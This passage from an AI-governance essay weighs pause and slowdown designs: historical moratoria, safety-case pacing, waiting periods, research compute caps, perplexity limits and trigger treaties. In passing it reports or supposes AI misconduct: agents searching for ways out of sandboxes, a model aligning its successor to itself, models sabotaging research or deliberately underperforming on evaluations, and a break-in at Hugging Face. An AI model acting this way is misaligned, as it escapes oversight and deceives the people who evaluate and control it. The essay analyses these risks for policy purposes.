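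Other replies point to restrictions that have lasted without a world government. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* noted that countries had mostly contained the spread of nuclear weapons. Another critic of Barnett suggested that a taboo could hold back AI as it has held back human cloning. Barnett replied that cloning a person is expensive and brings little profit, whereas anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it cheaply. This difference makes an indefinite pause harder to keep than a ban on cloning.

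David Manheim wants dangerous systems to stay restricted forever, with exceptions for systems that people can show to be safe, much as a country can ban nuclear tests and still build power stations. This approach needs no single date for everything to resume, but somebody must still decide which systems qualify.

Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, thinks a pause is unlikely to last for an extremely long time. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she compares people who worry about such a long pause to someone on fire who refuses help for fear of never getting warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it. She also thinks regulating too little would do far more harm than regulating too much.

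Her argument is persuasive against the fear that people would lose interest, but less so against Barnett's main concern, because people can want a technology and still be unable to meet the condition for using it. His concern applies most strongly to a pause that requires proof of safety and less to one that expires unless legislators renew it, although the latter could easily expire too soon.

### Whether the money would come back

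In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (30 November 2026), wolajacy argues that the danger of a permanent pause comes from investors rather than regulators. On this account, AI progress depends on cheaper computation and growing investment, and investment relies on momentum, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a long period in which money leaves the field. wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than accepting a moderate existential risk now.

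Even if investment never grew again, progress would slow a great deal but not stop. At Belrose's rate of hardware improvement, the same money would buy a training run with ten times as much computation after 8.3 years. At the fivefold annual growth used earlier to estimate the overhang, a tenfold increase would take 1.4 years. The two forces in wolajacy's argument also leave out better algorithms, which would shorten the delay if researchers kept finding them.

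Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, agrees that a pause would do serious financial damage. In an exchange included in *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, he doubts that the industry's present financial and corporate structure would survive one. But he expects others to look for new routes to advanced AI, perhaps ones designed to avoid the attention of those who wanted the pause. He fears that AI would start again under worse conditions, relying less on an international supply chain that governments can control. The post replies that a pause gives people time to improve the situation, including by making progress on alignment, so the world need not be in the same position when training resumes.

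Investment that leaves during a pause may return afterward. Leicht (2024) argued in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* that a plateau in AI would probably be temporary because cheaper computation and better algorithms would eventually revive interest. But he was writing about plateaus with economic or technical causes. After a legal pause, investors would also have to believe that governments wouldn't impose another one.

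In *Are we slowing down AI progress?*, the asset manager Invesco expects recent calls for a slowdown to unsettle the investment boom only briefly, because existing models are useful and more people will adopt them as they become cheaper. But asset managers have an interest in calm markets, and Invesco doubts that the labs are serious about slowing down, so its forecast is weak evidence of how investors would respond to a real halt.

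A loss of investment would also weaken the objection about overhang, because the jump in capabilities when the pause ends will be smaller if nobody keeps paying for new chips. Critics can reasonably worry about either outcome, but they can't consistently predict the worst version of both for the same pause.

### How three earlier moratoria ended

Barnett divided past moratoria into those that governments or scientists soon lifted and those that became indefinite bans. The three best-known cases fit this division poorly.

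| | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function research | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Scientists' fear that engineered microbes might spread disease | Accidents at US government laboratories, after a long dispute over experiments with bird flu | Public fear of fallout, and talks on a test ban |
| Scope | Two types of experiment, worldwide | New US federal funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Nuclear weapon tests by the US, the Soviet Union and Britain |
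| Compliance | Voluntary, and apparently very high | The government withheld new money, allowed some exceptions and asked existing projects to stop voluntarily | No treaty or inspections, but all three countries held back until 1961 |
| Duration | July 1974 to February 1975, seven months | October 2014 to December 2017, 38 months | November 1958 to September 1961, 34 months |
| Exit | Scientists agreed on rules for containment | The US health department adopted a review procedure | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
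| Result | Research resumed, under official US guidelines from 1976 | Funding resumed case by case, until a new halt in 2025 | A burst of tests, then a partial ban in 1963 |

None of the three pauses ended because somebody had proved the activity safe. In a July 1974 letter to *Science*, Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked colleagues to defer some recombinant DNA experiments until people understood the hazards better or could contain them adequately. At Asilomar, about 150 participants mainly chose containment. They matched riskier experiments with stricter precautions, including weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory, and kept the most dangerous experiments off limits. Officials relaxed the rules over the following years as experience accumulated.

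The 1974 pause on some genetic engineering experiments is the most encouraging precedent for a conditional pause, because people who wanted to resume still agreed to real restrictions. But the genetic engineering industry barely existed then, so scientists lost much less by waiting seven months than an AI developer would. Containment was also easier to trust, because the weakened bacteria could not search for a way out of the laboratory, whereas OpenAI's agents looked for ways out of their sandboxes.

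The gain-of-function pause shows how an outside body can end a halt without settling the dispute behind it. The US government commissioned a study of risks and benefits, consulted an advisory board and then wrote a procedure for reviewing dangerous projects, after which funding could resume. In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office criticised the procedure for not setting a clear standard for which projects needed review. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

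Barnett counted this pause among those that ended quickly, but 38 months would be a long time in AI. At ninefold annual growth, effective compute would increase about a thousandfold over that period. The government imposed the pause by withholding its own funding, so it had little control over private or foreign laboratories. The same method would barely affect frontier AI developers, which rely mainly on private money.

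The nuclear testing moratorium ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, although Barnett counted it among the moratoria that became indefinite bans. The Soviet Union carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The US resumed underground tests within two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. A country that prepares while others observe a pause can gain a considerable head start, and AI developers could gain one by designing their next training runs during the pause.

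The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, which could be mistaken for earthquakes, and these continued for decades. The lasting ban therefore covered roughly what countries could detect without inspecting each other's territory. A large explosion in the atmosphere spreads radioactive material that other countries can measure, but a training run leaves no comparable trace abroad. An AI agreement limited to what countries can detect from outside would probably miss many smaller runs.

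## Designs that combine a fixed limit with a trigger

Governments can combine a fixed limit with a stop triggered by a test result, as several proposals from 2026 do. Some of these proposals restrict part of AI development at all times and use measurements to set how strictly. Others set a limit now that takes effect only if a danger signal appears.

| Design | What it limits | What sets it off or changes it | How a developer could get around it |
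|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing by safety cases | Further development or release | Auditors find the safety case unconvincing | Put pressure on the auditors, or avoid tests that might go badly |
| Waiting period | Use of a new model to improve its successors | A much stronger model finishes training; an agency may extend the wait | Split one large improvement into several small ones, or call the work safety research |
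| Cap on research computation | Computation for experiments and training | Always in force; capability measurements tighten or loosen it | Let customers produce the training data |
| Evolving limit | How capable a model may be | A score on a shared measure | Add abilities that the measure misses |
| Treaty with a trigger | Whatever the parties choose, such as large training runs | An agreed danger signal | Deny that the signal has appeared |

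### Pacing by safety cases

Under pacing by safety cases, a company has to convince outside auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape human control. If it can't, it halts development until it has dealt with their concerns. OpenAI's guidelines for training runs work similarly, except that its own executives judge the case.

In August, AI Futures Project called a version of this approach its best guess at the ideal system, if governments could run it well. Several outside assessors would estimate the existential risk from each company's work over a coming period, and the government would cap the weighted average of their estimates. A company that caught a model trying to align its successor to itself would then have a reason to withdraw that model, which a general slowdown would not provide. The company would also have a reason to choose safer algorithms even if they were less efficient.

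The group's example of a ceiling was 1% per company per month. It assumed that development at full speed would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could lower this to about 40% while the US stayed ahead of China. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the combined risk is

1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42%

If a slowdown stretched the same progress over three years, the combined risk at that ceiling would be 66%. A monthly ceiling therefore has to fall as the slowdown gets longer, or the extra time may not reduce the total risk. The group admits that 1% is enormous compared with the US limit for aircraft, which is a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It also thinks companies might struggle to achieve even 1%.

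By 30 November the group was arguing against using this system for now. Alek Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, first objects that it may take effect too late. Even if auditors could recognise every dangerous release, somebody could still steal the algorithms or weights of a model the company had rightly withheld. A promise to stop later is also hard for others to believe, whereas a company that slows down today makes a sacrifice everyone can see. If the stop comes as a surprise, governments may have too little time to coordinate.

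Westover's second objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgement while companies pressed them to approve. Westover expects them to give in, so companies would carry on as dangerously as before, but with the auditors' approval. He adds that a regulator with such vague standards could easily favour one company over another.

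He also points out that the system discourages companies from releasing models or giving them tasks where they might behave badly, such as hacking tests. A company that never runs a test has no bad result to explain. Auditors could partly solve this by choosing the tests themselves.

Westover's second objection depends on his prediction about pressure. If nobody can make a convincing case for a dangerous model, strict auditors would approve none, and the system would work as a moratorium on such models. The system would become a formality only if the auditors were lenient. OpenAI's release of Astra, despite Apollo's doubts about what its tests proved, is some evidence that auditors would be lenient, but it is weak evidence because Apollo, unlike the auditors in this system, had no power to refuse approval.

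Companies already write safety cases, so this design is fairly feasible. Its credibility depends on who appoints the auditors and whether they can stop a training run. Of the five designs, it is the least robust against dangers that tests miss, unless auditors refuse approval when they don't know enough to judge the risk.

### Amodei's principles for a law

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" on the same day as Westover's post. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists his five proposals:

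- risk assessments before a company trains a frontier model or uses it internally
- independent testing, with government power to block unsafe models
- embedded evaluators
- a waiting period before a new model helps to build its successors
- safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance further

According to Lotz, he wants a federal law to be mainly a floor, so that states can go further in most areas.

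Amodei argues for blocking particular models on the grounds that the risk depends on what developers do as well as on what a model can do. Whether somebody can use a model for a cyberattack or to build a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and on how the developer tested them. On this view, a regulator should block a model whose abilities exceed what its safeguards can handle and let the others proceed, whereas a fixed limit would stop careful and careless developers alike. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". He opposes a general pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes people can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

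Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so the slowdown would probably need an international agreement. He still wants the government to have the power to block models. He expects bitter disputes over how to use that power, but he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. Amodei and AI Futures Project agree that the power should exist but disagree about whether it is enough, because Lifland and Westover also want limits that apply before anyone has judged a particular model.

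METR's study of Anthropic shows how hard it is to rely on thresholds. METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a confidence interval from 1.3 to 3 times. A doubling is also Anthropic's own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded from the study and Anthropic's policy that the company seemed to have crossed this threshold already. But the interval includes values below and above the threshold, so a regulator's decision would depend on who bore the burden of proof.

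Other critics doubt that Amodei's principles would restrain anyone. In his commentary on the essay, Mowshowitz argues that a company could easily game a mandatory risk report, and that tests and audits do little unless the law sets consequences for a bad result. He also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have not given embedded evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, instead objects, according to Freedom Bunker, that Amodei doesn't address how to restrain the officials who could shut AI down, and that the largest labs would end up writing the rules.

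The Frontier Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, has a narrower trigger. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). If "imminent" is read strictly, the secretary could not act while the danger was still some way off, which would strengthen Westover's first objection. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar instead want a permanent ban on superintelligence, which they define partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance. Their ban would not require a finding that a system is unsafe, but someone would still have to decide when a system had reached that level.

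### Waiting periods

The waiting period is the only one of Amodei's five proposals that holds a developer back even if nobody thinks its model is dangerous. For 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency extended the wait, a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make later models more capable. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control.

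He proposes a delay because AI's part in building AI grows gradually. Anthropic has used models for years to write code that filters training data, which raises little concern. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, which would build the next, with no human involvement. A waiting period gives people time to study each model before it helps build other models. Anthropic's 14-day version, which the company calls an experiment, applies to every new model that advances the frontier.

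Suppose a company finishes a new model every 90 days, and each model makes research 1.3 times as fast as the last one. Without a wait, researchers always use the newest model. With a 90-day wait, they can start using a model only when its successor is ready, so they stay one model behind and work at 77% (1/1.3) of the speed they would otherwise reach. Over four 90-day periods, research runs at 0.77, 1, 1.3 and 1.69 times the starting speed instead of 1, 1.3, 1.69 and 2.2. In those 360 days, the company does the amount of research that would take 428 days at the starting speed, instead of 557.

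That calculation assumes that new models still arrive on time, but slower research should delay them too. If models arrive at a steady pace while research speeds up 1.3-fold each time, each model must take 1.3 times as much research as the last. Under the wait, researchers work at the old speed for 90 days and finish only 77% of the research for the next model. They do the rest at the new speed, which takes another 21 days. In general, if a new model takes *T* days without a wait, makes research faster by a factor *a*, and has to wait *w* days, the time between models becomes

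*T*′ = *T* + *w*(1 − 1/*a*)

as long as *w* is no longer than *T*′. The table also includes a nine-month wait, which AI Futures Project suggested in August. That wait is too long for the formula, but the same reasoning applies with researchers up to three models behind.

| Wait | Time between models | Yearly growth in research speed | Delay of the fourth new model | Delay of the eighth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
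| None | 90 days | 2.9-fold | none | none |
| 14 days | 93 days | 2.8-fold | 13 days | 26 days |
| 60 days | 104 days | 2.5-fold | 55 days | 111 days |
| 90 days | 111 days | 2.4-fold | 83 days | 166 days |
| 9 months | 146 days, after a slower start | 1.9-fold | 246 days | 469 days |

AI Futures Project has made estimates with a much more detailed model. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay AI that fully automates AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. These figures are close to the delays of the fourth and eighth models in the example, but partly by luck, since 90 days and 1.3 are only illustrative values.

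Lifland's estimates for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous. His estimates for the 14-day wait assume that Anthropic maintains it throughout the period of rapid progress. All the estimates are medians of wide distributions, so the real delays could be much shorter or longer.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. If full automation is one to two years away, a two-month delay adds about 8% to 17% to the time left. Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants a longer one. Westover suggests six months, or a ban on doing AI research with any model made after January 2026.

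A waiting period causes the most delay when AI speeds up research most, which is one of its attractions. If each model in the example made research only 1.05 times as fast, a 90-day wait would lengthen the time between models by four days. If each model doubled the speed, it would add 45 days. People who doubt that AI will soon build better AI can therefore accept the rule and expect little delay, much as a sceptic can accept a conditional pause. The rule also doesn't need a treaty, though a company that adopts it alone loses some ground to its rivals.

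The definition of a much stronger model is the easiest part to game. A company could split a 1.3-fold improvement into two 1.14-fold steps and claim that neither is significant. It could also keep adjusting an old model without declaring a new one. The exemption for safety work is another way around Anthropic's rule, since a method for making models follow instructions may also make them more capable. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to recognise AI research in a company's records, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. If those details were settled, a breach would be fairly easy to prove, so a legal waiting period would be more credible than a duty to make a strong argument.

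The rule would give testers 60 to 90 days with a model before it could influence its successor, far longer than Apollo had with Astra before Astra's release. The wait would also delay any attempt by the model to sabotage research or pass its own aims on to its successor, even if every test had missed the problem. But the model could still do harm during training, evaluation or ordinary use, so the rule would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. When the wait ends, the model may start work on its successor unless the agency has found a reason to extend the wait, so a longer stop still depends on somebody recognising the danger.

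### Caps on computation for AI research

A cap on research computation covers the combined total of a company's experiments, including the thousands of smaller ones that a cap on training runs would leave unrestricted. AI Futures Project's version would require a company to use at least 70% of its computing power to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. The government would measure the companies' models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the percentages if progress was too fast.

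Westover also suggests limiting the computation spent on AI research to zero, or to 10% of its level at the end of 2026. A limit set as a percentage of a company's total computation would allow more research as that total grew. If a company had to cut research to a tenth of its previous share while its total computation grew fivefold a year, after 1.4 years its research would use as much computation as before the cut. Under a limit set as a fixed amount, it would never get back to that level.

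It is unclear how much such a cap would slow progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models progress as the product of training computation and better algorithms, which researchers find by running experiments. In that model, halving the growth rate of computation also halves the growth rate of time horizons, so a horizon that doubled every seven months would double every 14. But the model assumes, as the paper concedes is open to dispute, that software alone cannot produce runaway improvement, in which AI systems keep finding better algorithms without more chips. A research cap is meant partly to guard against that possibility.

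*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Peter Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much computation each took to develop. The results suggest that caps alone would not be enough to hold back innovation. However, among the improvements that used significant resources, the computation required doubled each year. If that continues, a type of experiment that needs an eighth of a fixed cap today would need all of it in three years. A fixed cap could therefore be weak at first and become stricter over time.

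Companies could get around the cap by having a customer generate training data and buying it back, or by training on records of customers' conversations. AI Futures Project would forbid both. It does not expect auditors to separate safety research from capabilities research, so it relies on publication instead. A company that secretly used its safety allowance to improve capabilities would bear the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. But the more a company has to publish, the less willing it will be to use its best models and methods in safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful.

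AI Futures Project also criticises its own proposal for adding most of the extra time while models are still fairly weak. It would prefer that time later, when the risks are greater and AI can help more with safety research. Adjusting the cap as capabilities rise would help, but it brings back the problem of models that do badly on purpose. The group thinks auditors could probably detect this by training a model further on research tasks and checking the company's records for signs that it taught the model to underperform.

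Of the designs one country could adopt alone, this one protects best against dangers the tests miss, because it restricts work on stronger models regardless of the results. It is also fairly credible, because auditors can check how much computation goes to customers, and a bribed official would find it harder to hide a breach of a percentage limit than a biased judgement about risk. But it does nothing about dangers from the models customers already use.

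Whether the US could adopt such a cap and keep its lead depends on how quickly China would catch up. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not copy American methods or learn from American models. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy and learn from. Each further step in ability also takes several times as much computation, so an American company that gave up half its research computation would lose much less than half its lead. ChinaTalk concludes that such restrictions would use up a considerable part of the lead but probably not all of it.

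### The evolving limit

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose a limit on how much smarter than people AI may become. The limit would rise as safety methods improved and as people's own abilities grew. It would apply even if developers had solved alignment, because they argue that something vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had suggested that developers might agree on a maximum yearly growth in frontier capability. The new proposal instead restricts the level that AI may reach before developers demonstrate better safeguards.

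OpenAI wants to define the levels by perplexity, together with other evaluations. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its perplexity over *n* tokens is

perplexity = exp[−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ]

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 10% has a perplexity of 10. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum perplexity for any model without further safeguards.

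Companies split text into tokens differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, each giving it a total log probability of −3,000. If one company splits the document into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,000 longer ones, their models' perplexities are about 10 and 20, respectively. An inspector could correct for this by dividing the total log probability by the number of characters instead of tokens. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them, but Amodei welcomed them as a step towards a common measure.

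A perplexity score does not show how far a model has surpassed people, so someone would have to choose which score is too low. OpenAI's other evaluations might detect abilities gained through reinforcement learning that perplexity misses, but they would have the usual weaknesses of tests.

To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its models. This requirement could stop training fairly soon if applied strictly. Astra was already harder to monitor than Sol, so a limit just above Sol's level might have blocked it.

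But no one is responsible for applying the proposal strictly. The essay relies on shared standards among developers and says that interpreting them "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". That makes the proposal easier to start than a law, but less credible when a company has a valuable model to release. In the accompanying post, Altman called it a "high-level idea" and said that the details would matter a lot. Because the proposal would limit general ability, it could protect people from some dangers that nobody has thought to test for, which a threshold for biology or hacking could not.

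### Treaties that wait for a signal

Countries could also negotiate a pause now and agree that it will begin when a particular danger signal appears. Fist and colleagues propose thresholds for automated AI research that would work similarly within the US. They argue that concrete thresholds may let people with different forecasts compromise. They also want the US to use its AI dialogue with China to develop guidelines for rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare ways to check compliance.

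The parties would have to agree on who decides that the signal has appeared. Suppose that it has, and that each of two governments independently has an 80% chance of acknowledging it. If both must agree, the treaty has a 64% chance (0.8²) of taking effect. If either can start the pause, the chance is 96% (1 − 0.2²). But if each government also has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, letting either one act alone raises the chance of an unnecessary pause from 0.25% to almost 10%.

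Governments would not be independent in practice, because the one with the stronger AI industry would have more reason to deny the signal. A reasonable compromise would let either government start a short pause but require both to extend it. MIRI's draft has a similar rule for emergency changes to its compute cap.

An incident such as the Hugging Face break-in is harder to deny than a test result, but it comes only after some harm. A measure of the pace of progress might provide a signal sooner, but could be as uncertain as METR's estimate for Anthropic. Countries might also rush to finish their largest training runs if they expected the signal soon, so the treaty would need to cover runs already under way.

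A treaty of this kind requires countries to give up little until the signal appears, which makes it more feasible than an immediate ban. It is credible only if the inspection system already works by then. Fist and colleagues propose building a data centre whose activity outsiders can fully verify, as well as sites for testing the necessary hardware. Countries could start registering chips straight away without anyone having to stop training. But a danger that produces no signal would not trigger the treaty, so in that respect the treaty is no more robust than a responsible scaling policy.

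Lifland wants the US to halt AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped. Nuclear arms treaties have usually taken longer than that to negotiate, so the US might have to resume before it had an agreement.
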